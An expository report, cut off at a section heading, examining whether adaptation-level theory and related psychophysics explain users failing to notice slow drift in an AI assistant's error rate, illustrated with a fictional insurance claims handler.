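# Adaptation Level and Trust in AI Assistants Whose Error Rates Drift

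## The question and the terms it needs

In the psychology of perception, adaptation level is the value of a stimulus that a person currently judges neutral, such as the water temperature that feels neither warm nor cold. In the 1940s the psychologist Harry Helson proposed that this neutral point is a weighted average of present, background and past stimuli, so it moves with new experience. People may therefore not notice a slow enough change, because their neutral point moves with it. The same reasoning might apply to AI assistants that answer questions and draft text, since these can get better or worse while people are using them. Users and their supervisors may get used to a slow decline and go on trusting the assistant as before. This is plausible, but it depends on several assumptions that are easy to confuse with one another.

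A claims handler at an insurance company, for example, uses an AI assistant to summarise medical reports and draft letters. She sends it 100 requests a week. At the start of January, 2% of its answers contain a mistake that matters. The rate rises steadily by one percentage point a month, reaching 8% at the end of June. She keeps using it throughout.

The case is fictional and the numbers are round. Wrong answers rise from two a week to eight, but the expected count grows by less than a quarter of an error each week, while chance alone moves a weekly count up or down by about two. Even if she caught and remembered every mistake, she would learn almost nothing by comparing this week with last week. The change would be obvious if she compared her first month (about 11 errors) with her sixth (about 32). So a user can miss a slow decline for purely statistical reasons, even without any psychological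 effect.

### Error rate and drift

An assistant's error rate is the share of its answers that are wrong, given a set of tasks and a standard for judging the answers. The rate depends on the tasks as well as the assistant. If the handler moves from one-page reports to forty-page hospital files, the error rate may rise even though the assistant hasn't changed.

Drift is a change in the error rate while the assistant is in use. The handler's assistant drifts in a ramp, which is a gradual rise. If its error rate had risen by all six percentage points overnight at the end of March, the change would have been a step. She would receive about 130 wrong answers over the half-year in either case, so any difference in her reaction has to come from the shape and timing of the change. Drift can also be downward. When an assistant's error rate falls from 8% to 2%, trust that lags behind the improvement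 will be too low.

Some writers define drift more narrowly. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) limits "model drift" to shifts in a model's output that do not come from an update visible to the team deploying it. This report uses "drift" for both announced and unannounced changes, because who knew about a change matters little for a user's trust.

### How an assistant changes while its name stays the same

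The system behind a product can change while the product's name stays the same. Much software reaches a language model through an API, an interface by which one program sends requests to another, and a provider can point a model name in the API at an updated version without changing the name. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, compared results for ChatGPT-5 under one such name from mid-August and early October 2025. In August, negative behaviours outnumbered positive ones roughly ten to one in conversations with a simulated user. By October, positive behaviours outnumbered negative ones by about the same ratio. This was an improvement in conduct rather than in error rate, but a user could not have detected it from the name.

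Outsiders cannot easily tell how often this happens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (addresses at which providers serve a model) and tracked the probabilities attached to the first fragment of the reply. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, a little under one per endpoint per year of observation. This method can show that something changed, but cannot distinguish new hardware from a new model, or an improvement from a decline.

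An assistant's error rate depends on its settings as well as its model. In March 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, lowered the default amount of reasoning in its coding tool, and in April it added a length limit to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), both changes made answers worse, though the model names stayed the same. Faults in the systems that run a model can also make answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes such faults, including one that sent requests to the wrong servers.

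The error rate may also drift because users change while the assistant stays the same. When OpenAI investigated complaints about its coding tool Codex, it found several smaller causes but no single large fault. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) lists one of these causes as a growing share of sessions in which the model had to work from summaries of its own earlier conversation. OpenAI also saw users connecting more external tools. Harder work alone can raise an error rate. Anthropic's Economic Index report of January 2026 found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a human longer. Experience may offset this, since Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* found that long-standing users attempted higher-value tasks and also got successful answers more often.

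When a new version of the assistant or an edited prompt changes the error rate, it does so in a step. A ramp is more likely when people bring slightly harder work each month, when a fault affects a growing share of requests, or when a series of small steps come too close together to tell apart.

### Trust and reliance

Everyday speech uses "trust" for a belief, a feeling and an act. Lee and See separated the three in *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people work with machines such as autopilots and process controllers. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. They base this definition on a chain borrowed from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour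 as far as circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude in this chain, and reliance is a behaviour.

The handler's estimate that one answer in fifty is wrong is a belief. Her readiness to depend on the assistant is an attitude, and sending its letter without opening the medical report is reliance. Lee and See treat the belief as a basis for trust. In this report, "trust" will mean both the attitude and the belief that supports it, because when an error rate changes, only the belief can be compared with the facts.

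Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". Reliance also depends on workload, self-confidence, perceived risk and the effort of switching the machine on or off. Suppose that in April the handler begins to suspect the summaries. Her trust drops, but she has a backlog and checking one summary takes ten minutes, so she goes on sending the letters. Her colleague trusts the assistant as much as before, but he relies on it less because a new rule obliges him to read every source document himself. Raees and Papangelis (2026) make the same point in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* about people who have little trust in a system but have to use it. A log of accepted answers therefore gives only weak evidence about trust, as a trust questionnaire does about reliance.

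Trust calibration is how closely trust matches what the system can do. Over-trust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities. Lee and See call trust that falls short of them distrust, while Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, prefer "undertrust" for language models. They also describe over-trust as excessive reliance, which blurs Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance.

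In January the handler correctly believes that 2% of the assistant's answers are wrong. By the end of June, 8% are wrong. If she still believes 2%, she over-trusts the assistant by six percentage points. If she now believes 8%, her trust is well calibrated again, but she still does not know which answers are wrong. Raees and Papangelis use the term "appropriate reliance" for accepting the right answers and rejecting the wrong ones. To do that, she has to judge each answer, and knowing the average error rate is not enough.

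Lee and See use two further terms that apply closely to drift. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in the machine's capability produces only a small change in trust. Temporal specificity is how promptly trust reflects changes in capability. A user with low temporal specificity responds only to long-run changes and misses temporary ones.

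The phrase "getting used to errors" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to a change in the handler's expected quality or in her acceptance standard. Her expected quality is the error rate she believes the assistant has, and her acceptance standard is the error rate she is willing to tolerate. She may correctly come to expect an error rate of 8% instead of 2% and well complain about it, but if the rate she tolerates also moves from 2% to 8%, she will accept work in June that she would have refused in January.

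### The hypothesis in four premises

Adaptation-level theory can predict how trust changes as an assistant's error rate drifts only if four conditions hold. Any one of them could fail while the others hold.

1. People judge an assistant's quality against a running average of the quality they have recently met. Call that average the perceived baseline. On this premise 8% looks fairly normal to the handler at the end of June, because a month earlier she was already living with 7%, whereas a colleague who last used the assistant in January finds it poor. It would count against the premise if the two of them, shown the same week's answers, rated them alike. It would also count against it if users compared the assistant with something that stays put, such as the accuracy the provider advertises, their own work or a clear memory of the first week.

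2. Responsiveness is weak near that average. A baseline that trails behind a steady decline leaves a small, steady gap between what the user is used to and what she gets. If people reacted in proportion to the gap, the handler would be mildly dissatisfied for months and might act on it. The hypothesis needs her to react less than that, or not at all: either the gap stays below a noticing threshold, the smallest difference she registers as a change, or it falls in an insensitive zone around the baseline where differences produce little response. Reactions that stay proportional down to the smallest gaps would tell against this, and reactions that are *steepest* close to the baseline would tell against it more strongly. The test has to be a fair one, though. A perfect record-keeper would also miss a quarter of an error a week, so the gaps that people overlook must be ones that a careful count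 of the same answers would have revealed.

3. Trust follows the average with a slow lag. The usual measure of a lag is the time constant, the time a running average takes to close about 63% of the gap after a sudden change. For drift over half a year, "slow" has to mean weeks or months. Trust that collapsed after one bad letter would contradict the premise, and so would trust that kept pace with the current error rate or trust that never moved. A single questionnaire at the end of an experiment cannot distinguish these cases. Most earlier research took such a snapshot, as Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, point out. There is also a tension with weak responsiveness near the baseline. If the handler's baseline and her trust both run two months behind, she will believe in an error rate of about 6% when the true rate is 8%. Those two points are her over-trust,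 and they are also the gap that she has to overlook. A longer lag makes the over-trust worse but the decline easier to notice; a shorter one hides the decline and leaves her nearly calibrated. The hypothesis works only if the lag is of middling length or the insensitive zone is wide.

4. Organisations adjust as individuals do. The insurer has an acceptance standard of its own, perhaps the share of faulty letters that a team leader will let pass in a monthly sample, and on this premise the standard slides with recent results much as one person's would. A written limit that holds through June would be evidence against it, as would managers who pull out the January figures and compare. Harder to interpret is a standard that does slide, but because of a backlog, a budget cut or staff turnover. Pressures of that kind would lower it even if the assistant's quality stayed flat, which gives a way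 to tell them from adaptation. A team leader whose report compares each month only with the month before presents a different difficulty. She has written a moving baseline into the procedure, and the decline could slip past her although nobody's perception has adapted to anything.

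## Helson's law of adaptation level

The idea of a movable neutral point comes from research on colour vision. Helson wanted to explain why the same surface can look coloured or colourless depending on the light and surroundings. He used the concept of "adaptation reflectance", the reflectance that looks neutral in a given scene. Edwards (2018), in *Harry Helson's Adaptation-Level Theory, Happiness Treadmills, and Behavioral Economics*, traces the concept's spread into general psychology and eventually economics.

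For brightness, Helson averaged the background with the samples lying on it. *Methods of adaptation level* (2014) gives the rule, which in cleaned-up notation is

A = K · (A₀³ · Ā)^(1/4)

Here A is the brightness that looks neutral, A₀ is the brightness of the background, Ā is the logarithmic mean of the samples' brightnesses, and K is a constant. The formula has no term for brightnesses seen in the past. The background enters the product three times and the samples once, so the background has three quarters of the influence. Doubling its brightness raises the neutral point by 68%, while doubling the brightness of every sample raises it by only 19%.

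### The general formula

Helson applied the approach to lifted weights in 1947 and to frames of reference in general a year later, in *Adaptation-level as a basis for a quantitative theory of frames of reference* (1948). In its general form, which Helson's 1964 book *Adaptation-Level Theory* sets out, three groups of stimuli share in the neutral point:

A = S^p · C^q · R^r, where p + q + r = 1

A is the adaptation level. S is the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n values) of the focal stimuli, the ones a person is judging. C is the background, or an "anchor" that the person meets alongside the focal stimuli. R is the residual, which covers earlier experience. *Psychophysical research and map reading analysis* also counts emotional influences and stimulation recalled from memory as residual. The exponents p, q and r are the shares of influence of S, C and R, and they can differ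 between tasks.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted average: log A = p·log S + q·log C + r·log R. Helson averaged logarithms because the senses respond roughly to ratios, as Weber's law describes. An extra 100 g is obvious in a 100 g jar but hard to feel in a heavy suitcase. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 100 g to 200 g is as large as the step from 200 g to 400 g.

In an example with invented exponents, someone judges five jars weighing 200, 250, 300, 350 and 400 g, whose geometric mean is 291 g. She lifts a 900 g anchor before each jar. The series has an exponent of 0.6, the anchor and her past experience have exponents of 0.2 each, and her past experience is equivalent to 250 g. The neutral weight is then 291^0.6 × 900^0.2 × 250^0.2, or about 354 g. The 300 g jar is 15% lighter than that, so she should call it light. With a 90 g anchor instead, the neutral weight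 is about 223 g. The same jar is now 34% heavier than neutral, so she should call it heavy.

R is the formula's weak point because an experimenter can weigh the jars and the anchor but can't measure a lifetime of lifting things. The experimenter has to infer R from the part of the neutral point that the other two terms don't explain, which makes the formula easy to fit after the fact. It makes firm predictions mainly when the experimenter changes S or C and can assume that R stays constant.

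### What happened when people lifted weights

In Helson's 1947 experiments, people lifted two weights in succession and judged only the second, choosing among nine categories from "very, very light" to "very, very heavy". Helson did not define the categories. After some trials, the experimenter reminded people to judge each weight "as it is and not as you think it should be". Nobody had to compare the second weight with the first, but Helson included the first when he calculated the neutral point, and expected it to count for more than it would as an ordinary member of the series.

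Steger and O'Reilly (1970), in *Simultaneously contrasting anchors*, ran a two-handed version with 40 students. Each student reached through a panel that hid the weights, held an anchor in each hand for about five seconds, and three seconds later received two equal jars from a series of 200 to 400 g. On a nine-point scale, the average rating of the series was about 2.7 when both anchors weighed 900 g and about 7.6 when both weighed 90 g. The jars were the same, so the neutral weight must have been higher after the heavy anchors than after the light ones, though Steger and O'Reilly do not convert the ratings into a neutral weight in grams.

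These ratings also give some support for using logarithms. The heavy anchor is much further than the light one from the middle of the series in grams (600 g against 210 g), so with a plain average it would shift the adaptation level nearly three times as far. The two anchors are almost equally far away as ratios, since 900 g is about 3.1 times the series' geometric mean and that mean is about 3.2 times 90 g. The ratings moved by similar amounts, to 2.3 points below the middle category and 2.6 points above it. The comparison is rough, because a nine-point scale compresses extreme judgments and the students never rated the series without an anchor.

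Steger and O'Reilly then put a 900 g anchor in one hand and a 90 g anchor in the other. The heavy anchor lowered the ratings for the hand that had held 90 g, though they stayed on the heavy side of the scale. The light anchor had no reliable effect on the hand that had held 900 g. If everything went into a single pool, two anchors at nearly equal distances should have cancelled out and left the ratings for both hands near the middle of the scale. The students seem instead to have had two neutral points at once, which influenced each other unequally.

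Helson's formula also predicts the effects of very light anchors poorly. Because it works with ratios, replacing a 5 g anchor with a 0.5 g one should lower the neutral weight by the same proportion as replacing a 900 g anchor with a 90 g one, which is 37% with the exponents used above. *Minimally effective interpolated stimuli in weight discrimination* (Bell and Baggett, 1970) reports that Helson found a 5 g anchor made people judge a 200 to 400 g series as heavier, but a 0.5 g anchor had no effect. Bell and Baggett suspected that the effort of moving the hand had masked the lighter anchor. They placed the weights on the still palms of 24 soldiers, using a series of 100 to 300 g, and found that 0.5 g did shift the ratings. But its effect did not differ reliably from that of 5 g, despite the tenfold difference in weight. The psychologist Viktor Sarris had already found in 1967 that extreme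 weights move the neutral point less than Helson's formula implies.

The direction of the shift can depend on how far the anchor is from the series. In *Assimilation and contrast effects of anchoring stimuli on judgments* (1958), Muzafer Sherif and colleagues used anchors equal to the heaviest weight in a series and anchors increasingly far above it. The distant anchors made the series seem lighter, as Helson's theory predicts, but an anchor equal to the heaviest weight made it seem heavier.

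The experiments therefore support a modest version of the law. Lifting one weight changes how people rate the next, usually by contrast, and ratios describe the effect better than differences as long as the anchors are not extreme. For an AI assistant, the two-handed result may matter most. The claims handler could have one baseline for one-page reports and another for forty-page hospital files. If her work shifts towards the long files, the overall error rate she sees will rise even though what she regards as normal for each kind has not changed.

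### From a pool to a running average

Helson's formula gives a weight to past experience but does not distinguish recent experience from older experience, which a theory of drift needs to do. In *Hedonic Adaptation*, a review of how people get used to good and bad circumstances, Frederick and Loewenstein (1999) note that the theory treats a fancy restaurant dinner last week the same as one last year.

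One way to supply it is to let the previous adaptation level stand for the whole of the past. Leave out the background, call the quality a person meets in period t x(t), and call the baseline B(t). If the newest experience has a share a, between 0 and 1, and the old baseline has the rest, the next baseline is (1 − a)·B(t) + a·x(t). Rearranged, this is

B(t+1) = B(t) + a[x(t) − B(t)]

In each period, the baseline B moves a fraction a of the way toward what has just happened, x. The baseline is therefore a weighted average of all past experience. The latest period has weight a, the one before it a(1 − a), the one before that a(1 − a)², and so on. With a = 0.5, these weights are 50%, 25% and 12.5%. If x and B are logarithms, the result is a geometric average like Helson's, but most later models use the plain values.

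Frederick and Loewenstein work through an example week for an encyclopaedia salesman who has been selling three a day. In their example, a is 0.5.

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, x | 3 | 5 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Baseline, B | 3 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.25 |
| Difference, x − B | 0 | +2 | +8 | −4 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

Five sales on Tuesday feel like a good day. Twelve sales on Wednesday then raise the baseline, so five sales on Friday feel like a bad day. By Sunday the baseline has fallen enough that five sales feel almost normal again.

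The equation does not specify the length of a period or the value of a. With a = 0.5, the time constant is about 1.4 periods, which could be a day and a half or six weeks, depending on the length of a period. Helson's law contains no universal time constant, so the claim that users adapt to an assistant *slowly* requires an additional assumption.

The weight experiments, if anything, suggest fast adaptation. Steger and O'Reilly's anchors took effect within three seconds. Bell and Baggett put every soldier through all five conditions with a minute's rest between them, and the ratings still differed between conditions. Lockhead, in *Context defines psychology*, mentions visual demonstrations in which the effect of context appears too quickly for adaptation to explain it. The baseline for AI assistants could still be slow, because a person feels the weight of a jar at once but needs many answers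 to learn an error rate. However, a time constant of weeks or months needs its own evidence.

It also matters whether the baseline moves with time or with use. If a is 0.01 per answer, the time constant is about 100 answers. The handler receives that many in a week, but a colleague who asks five questions a week would need 20 weeks. Two people with the same psychology could therefore react very differently to the same drift.

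Error rates raise a problem of scale that lifted weights do not. Suppose a handler has seen an assistant get 2% of its answers wrong in one month and 8% in a later one. If the months are weighted equally, the geometric mean of the error rates is 4%, but the geometric mean of the success rates, 98% and 92%, corresponds to an error rate of about 5%. The decline is a fourfold increase in errors but only a 6% drop in correct answers, so Helson's law predicts a striking deterioration on the first measure and a barely perceptible one on the second. The law gives no reason to prefer either measure, so the choice would have to depend on whether the handler attends to the mistakes or to the work that gets done.

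A single fixed value of a may also be too simple. Frederick and Loewenstein cite a proposal that people get used to improvements faster than to deteriorations, which would require a larger a for gains than for losses. They also point out that memorable events can affect judgments for longer than any fading average would predict. According to memoirs that the psychologist Allen Parducci collected as evidence, Russian émigrés who had lost their fortunes in 1917 kept comparing their lives with that wealth for decades. A user who vividly remembers how good the assistant was in its first week might likewise keep comparing it with that week, and her baseline would then hardly move.

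### Stevens: perhaps only the words change

The psychophysicist S. S. Stevens objected in 1958 that much of Helson's evidence concerned language. People call the same jar "very heavy" among light jars and "very light" among heavy ones, but they may feel the same weight each time and fit the available words to the set in front of them. Frederick and Loewenstein find this explanation more plausible than a change in perception for that kind of result. Telling people to judge each weight "as it is" does not help, because "heavy" has no meaning without something to compare the weight with.

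To answer Stevens, a researcher needs a measure that does not depend on the choice of words, such as discrimination. Relabelling a jar should not make it easier or harder to tell from a slightly heavier one, but *Fechner's elusive parallel law* reports that adaptation to weights and other stimuli changes discrimination as well as perceived intensity. A researcher can also measure bodily responses. In a 1974 experiment that Frederick and Loewenstein describe, people who had already been exposed to a threat rated a new situation as less threatening, and their skin conductance, a sign of arousal, was also lower.

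Behaviour can also be hard to interpret. Frederick and Loewenstein describe a 1995 study in which injured veterans held a finger in water at 48°C. Those with severe past injuries called it painful after 10.1 seconds and kept the finger in for 58 seconds, compared with 4.7 and 27 seconds for those with milder injuries. The severely injured veterans may have felt less pain, but they may also have had a different idea of what counts as pain and how much of it a person should tolerate. Stevens's objection thus does not explain adaptation in general, but it remains a good reason to doubt any particular finding that rests on ratings alone.

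Suppose the handler rates her assistant "fine" in January and again in June. She may not have noticed the decline. Or she may know that 8% of its answers are now wrong and mean "fine, as these things go", in which case she has changed what she means by the word, and possibly her acceptance standard too. A satisfaction survey cannot distinguish these cases, but a question with a fixed unit could, such as how many of the next 100 summaries will contain a mistake that matters. If she answers "about eight", Stevens's explanation fits her well.

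The same doubt applies to the comparison between the handler and a colleague who last used the assistant in January. If the two rate the same week's answers differently, they may have different baselines or may use the rating scale differently. They should also estimate the number of errors, or say which of two unlabelled batches of answers is worse.

Helson's neutral point is where a person has no reaction, but an ordinary experience can still be pleasant or unpleasant. Frederick and Loewenstein suggest adding a constant to the model for the value of an experience that is exactly as good as usual (an average pizza still tastes good). They also cite evidence that context makes bad things less bad without making them good. For example, people who usually lose more than fifty dollars at cards do not count a fifty-dollar loss as a success. By the same reasoning, the handler could get used to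 wrong letters and still dislike every one of them, while calling the assistant "fine" because it saves her two hours a day.

### Parducci: the average is the wrong summary

Parducci accepted that people judge things by their context but denied that they compare them with its average. His range-frequency theory, from the 1960s, combines two other comparisons. One is the position of a stimulus between the lowest and highest values in its context. The other is its rank, the share of the context that lies below it. The judgment is a compromise:

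J = w·R + (1 − w)·F

In this formula, R is the position in the range (not Helson's residual), from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and F is the rank on the same scale. The weight w is often close to one half.

Frederick and Loewenstein give the example of a salesman who earns $0, $95, $100, $100 and $90 on five successive days. The last day is good by range, because $90 is well above the midpoint of $50, but poor by rank, because it is below the median of $95. How the day feels therefore depends on w. The mean is $77, so comparing $90 with the mean would simply make it a good day.

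The disagreement with Helson is clearest when two contexts have the same mean. Two users might each remember four weeks with an assistant, the first with 1, 6, 6 and 6 wrong answers and the second with 2, 2, 6 and 9. Both sets have an arithmetic mean of 4.75 and a geometric mean of about 3.8. If the four weeks are weighted equally, a baseline set at either mean predicts that both users will give the same judgment of a week with six errors.

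Range-frequency theory predicts that they will not. Let 0 be the best judgment and 1 the worst, and set w to one half. A week with six errors has the same rank for both users, so F is 0.67 if tied weeks share their average rank. Six is the most errors the first user has seen in a week, so R is 1 and the judgment is 0.83. The second user remembers a week with nine errors, so her R is 0.57 and her judgment is 0.62. Both users received 19 wrong answers over the four weeks, but the nine-error week makes the second user's average judgment less harsh, at 0.45 compared with 0.63 for the first.

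Helson's and Parducci's theories agree when the values in a context are evenly spread, so the mean may be adequate for an assistant whose quality varies regularly. Helson's prediction could also be defended by treating an extreme week as an anchor and giving it extra weight in the average, but this defense is weaker because the weights are chosen after seeing the judgments. Parducci's objection doesn't refute Helson's central idea, since in both theories whether a user judges the assistant "fine" depends on what the user has met before.

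The choice of theory matters a great deal for steady drift, though. If the error rate rises every month, the latest month is always the worst so far, so it is at the top of the range and has the highest rank however far back the user remembers. A moving average can follow a gradual decline closely enough that the present looks nearly normal. But range-frequency theory predicts that a user who compares whole months will find each new one worse than any she has experienced, which would make a judgment of "fine" in June hard to explain.

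Chance weakens the prediction for someone who compares weeks. The handler's weekly counts are so noisy that the latest week is often not the worst within any one month, but it usually ranks among the worst over half a year. Whether she notices would then depend on how far back she compares, and Parducci's theory is no more definite about this than Helson's. Birnbaum and Rouvere (2025), in *Range-frequency models of within-subjects contextual effects*, tested an extension in which people compromise between the current comparison and those from earlier trials. Their participants judged hypothetical salaries within an experiment, so the results don't show whether a user in June still has January in mind.

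## Whether people respond less near their baseline

Helson's law gives a person's neutral point, but not how strongly she reacts to things slightly better or worse than neutral. Richards, Gómez and Printezis (2014), in *Hysteresis, Price Acceptance, and Reference Prices*, note this gap in research that applied the law to shopping, which established that a price's distance from the customary price matters but not how large that distance must be before people buy differently. The second premise, that people respond weakly near their baseline, therefore needs separate evidence.

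The premise could mean that quality equal to the baseline feels neutral, that people ignore small departures from it, or that their response curve is flat around it. These claims are not equivalent. Let d be the gap between the quality a person encounters and the quality she is used to. If her response is 2d, the baseline feels neutral, but she reacts to every gap in proportion to its size. If her response is d³, the curve is flat around the baseline. A gap of 1 produces a response of 1, but a gap of 0.1 produces only 0.001. If her response is √d for positive gaps and −√|d| for negative ones, the curve is steepest at the baseline, and a gap of 0.1 produces a response of about 0.32.

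The baseline feels neutral on all three curves, so evidence that the neutral point can move, which is most of what the weight-lifting experiments provide, doesn't help to choose between them. People could also ignore small gaps under any of the three, because judgments are noisy and a person will miss any gap that is small compared with the noise. With the square-root curve she would miss fewer gaps near the baseline than elsewhere, but she would still miss some.

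### Weber's law

The physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber studied the smallest difference that people can notice between two weights. He found that it is roughly a constant fraction of the weight they start from:

ΔI / I = k

Here, I is the starting intensity, ΔI is the just noticeable difference, and k is the Weber fraction. If k is 5%, a person can just tell 105 g from 100 g, but needs 210 g to notice a change from 200 g. The law fails for very faint stimuli and holds only approximately for loudness. Experimenters typically ask which of two stimuli is greater and set the just noticeable difference where people answer correctly about three times in four. People still do better than chance with smaller differences, so the threshold is not a sharp boundary.

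Weber's law supports the claim that people miss small gaps, but not the claim that the response curve is flat near the adaptation level, because the same fraction applies to any pair of weights, whether or not the person has got used to one of them. Gustav Fechner, who built on Weber's experiments, assumed that every just noticeable difference adds the same amount to the sensation. Adding up these steps gives R = K log S + a, where R is the response, S is the stimulus, and K and a are constants. The slope of this curve is K/S, so the curve gradually gets less steep as the stimulus grows but is never flat, even at the adaptation level.

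Chance also limits how soon anyone can detect a small change in an error rate. Suppose the claims handler knew for certain that her assistant's error rate had been 2%. To have an 80% chance of recognising a rise to 3%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, she would need about 1,400 answers, or fourteen weeks of work. If she missed the rise before then, that would not be evidence that people respond less near their baseline.

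### Discrimination after adaptation

Experiments on the senses can directly test whether the response curve flattens at the baseline. The experimenter sets the baseline by exposing people to one stimulus for a while, then measures how well they tell similar stimuli apart. If the curve flattened at the baseline, people would be worst at telling stimuli apart there.

Mao, Rothkopf and Stocker (2025), in *Adaptation optimizes sensory encoding for future stimuli*, found the opposite. Five people looked at patterns with a single slant for a minute, then judged which of two briefly displayed patterns pointed further clockwise. They saw the adapting slant again for five seconds before every judgment. In a control condition, the adapting patterns contained all orientations equally. Compared with the control condition, adapting to one slant made people better at telling apart patterns close to that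 slant, slightly worse a little way from it, and slightly better at right angles to it. Total precision across all orientations hardly changed, with precision defined as the inverse of the discrimination threshold. Adaptation had redistributed sensitivity, and the largest share of the gain was at the baseline.

An orientation is an imperfect stand-in for an error rate because it has no high or low end, but similar results exist for quantities that have both. In *Evidence for the intrinsically nonlinear nature of receptive fields in vision* (2020), participants adjusted a row of grey patches until the steps from black to white all looked equal. On a uniform background, perceived brightness changed most steeply with actual brightness near the brightness of the background, an effect called crispening. *Visual adaptation and face perception* (2011) describes the same effect for colour, where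 people discriminate best near the background colour to which they have adapted.

That review suggests that this is because nerve signals have a limited range and saturate when a stimulus is far from the average. They are therefore most informative when the steepest part of their response curve is where most stimuli fall. Suppose a signal rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped (logistic) curve centred on the baseline. Its slope is 0.25 at the baseline and about 0.105 two units away, so a small difference between stimuli there has to be about 2.4 times as large to change the signal by the same amount.

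Adaptation dulls some responses. According to *Contrast Adaptation Contributes to Contrast-Invariance of Orientation Tuning of Primate V1 Cells* (2009), people who have adapted to a pattern's contrast need more contrast to detect a similar pattern, and clearly visible patterns look fainter to them. *Sensory Adaptation in the Whisker-Mediated Tactile System* (2021) describes an experiment in which adaptation made rodents worse at detecting that a whisker had moved, but better at telling which one. Keefe, Dzhelyova and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptation improves face trustworthiness discrimination*, cite a similar result for speed perception: people who had watched a constant speed misjudged that speed but became more sensitive to changes in it. If trust worked this way, the handler might lose her sense of how good the assistant is in absolute terms but still quickly notice a sudden change.

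Keefe and colleagues' experiments come closest to testing trust, but they tested only how trustworthy faces look. They blended photographs into a graded series of faces, from trustworthy to untrustworthy, and asked participants which of two faces looked more untrustworthy. Looking at an untrustworthy face for forty seconds improved discrimination among similarly untrustworthy faces, while adapting to a trustworthy face did not. With trustworthy test faces, the pattern reversed. The improvement carried over from a man's face to a woman's, where the threshold fell from 4.9 to 4.2 steps on a 100-step scale. The effects were small, the groups were small and included some of the researchers, and earlier studies of faces had mixed results. The evidence for shapes is more consistent. All 20 participants in *Adaptation decorrelates shape representations* (2018) discriminated better among the kind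 of shape they had adapted to.

People can lose their extra sensitivity near the baseline when their surroundings vary. Crispening disappeared when the grey patches lay on a speckled black-and-white background. In *Neural circuits underlying auditory contrast gain control and their perceptual implications* (2020), eight listeners compared the loudness of two short noises, and their just noticeable difference was on average 39% larger when the surrounding sounds varied widely in level than when they were more even. An assistant's weekly mistakes are more like the speckled background than the uniform one. The sensory evidence therefore counts against the idea that adaptation flattens the response curve near the baseline, but it doesn't guarantee users will be especially alert there.

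### Prices that shoppers let pass

Shopping offers better evidence for an insensitive zone. Marketing researchers use "reference price" for the price a shopper treats as normal, and "latitude of price acceptance" for a range around it within which price changes hardly affect what she buys.

The term "latitude of acceptance" originally had a slightly different meaning. Downey (1973), in *An exploratory investigation into the perception of price*, defines it as the range of prices that buyers judge acceptable. In the early studies she reviews, researchers asked people below what price they would suspect that a radio was of poor quality, and above what price they would find it too expensive. These questions measure which prices people accept, and someone willing to pay anything from $10 to $18 for a shirt can still tell that $18 is more than $10.

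Kalyanaram and Little (1994), in *An Empirical Analysis of Latitude of Price Acceptance in Consumer Package Goods*, used checkout records from shopper panels for sweetened and unsweetened drinks, with four brands in each category. They found a zone around the reference price in which shoppers were insensitive to price. The zone was wider for people with higher average reference prices and for people more loyal to a brand. It was narrower for people who bought often, which Kalyanaram and Little attributed to their better knowledge of the range of prices. If the same held for AI assistants, the handler, who makes 100 requests a week, would have a narrower zone than a colleague who makes five, unless her loyalty to the product widened it.

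Assimilation-contrast theory, which Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland developed in social psychology, would explain a weaker response near the baseline. In this theory, people judge a new stimulus against an anchor, and it seems closer to the anchor than it is if it is nearby (assimilation) and further away than it is if it is distant (contrast). Sherif's weight-lifting experiments had found both effects. A shopper used to paying $2.00 might therefore see $2.10 as almost the usual price, but $2.80 as outrageous. The resulting response curve has a flat middle and steep sides, as the premise requires. The flat middle comes from assimilation, which Helson's averaging formula does not include.

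Broader sales data only partly fit this curve. Pauwels, Franses and Srinivasan (2003), in *Reference-based transitions in short-run price elasticity*, studied 100 brands in 25 categories of supermarket goods. They estimated price elasticity, the percentage change in sales for a 1% change in price, both near a reference price and further away. For about half of the brands, sales responded to the gap between current and past prices. The response to price cuts was weaker near the past price and grew stronger once the cut exceeded about 20%, as assimilation-contrast theory predicts. But the response to price rises was stronger near the past price and weakened beyond about 12%. With competitors' prices as the reference, the response to both cuts and rises was strongest close to the reference.

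An increase in errors is a loss to the user, so it resembles a price rise more than a price cut. On this evidence, there is no insensitive zone for small increases in errors, where the hypothesis requires one.

*A semiparametric approach to estimating reference price effects in sales response models* (Aschersleben and Steiner, 2022) estimated how sales of eight brands of orange juice responded to changes from the previous week's price, without assuming the shape of the response curve in advance. Price rises, whether large or small, had little or no effect beyond that of the higher price itself. Price cuts had stronger effects, but the shape of the curve varied from brand to brand. The nearly flat curve for rises gives no sign of a zone of weaker response around the baseline, because the response did not become steeper for larger rises. The greater response to cuts also conflicts with *Empirical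 Generalizations from Reference Price Research* (1995), which concluded that buyers respond more to prices above the reference than below it.

Where a zone exists, shoppers may have noticed the change and chosen to wait, as Richards and colleagues propose. Buying now means giving up the chance of a better price later, and that chance is worth more when prices are volatile, so a sensible shopper doesn't respond to moderate changes. They found that the zone widened with volatility in household purchases of groceries such as cereal and yogurt. They regard this as evidence for waiting over the psychological explanations, which in their view do not predict it. The loudness experiment weakens that inference, since people also perceive small differences less well when everything around them varies. But people may still wait in this way when an AI assistant's error rate changes. A handler who sees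 a few more mistakes than usual may reasonably decide to wait another month before changing how she works.

### Prospect theory's curve

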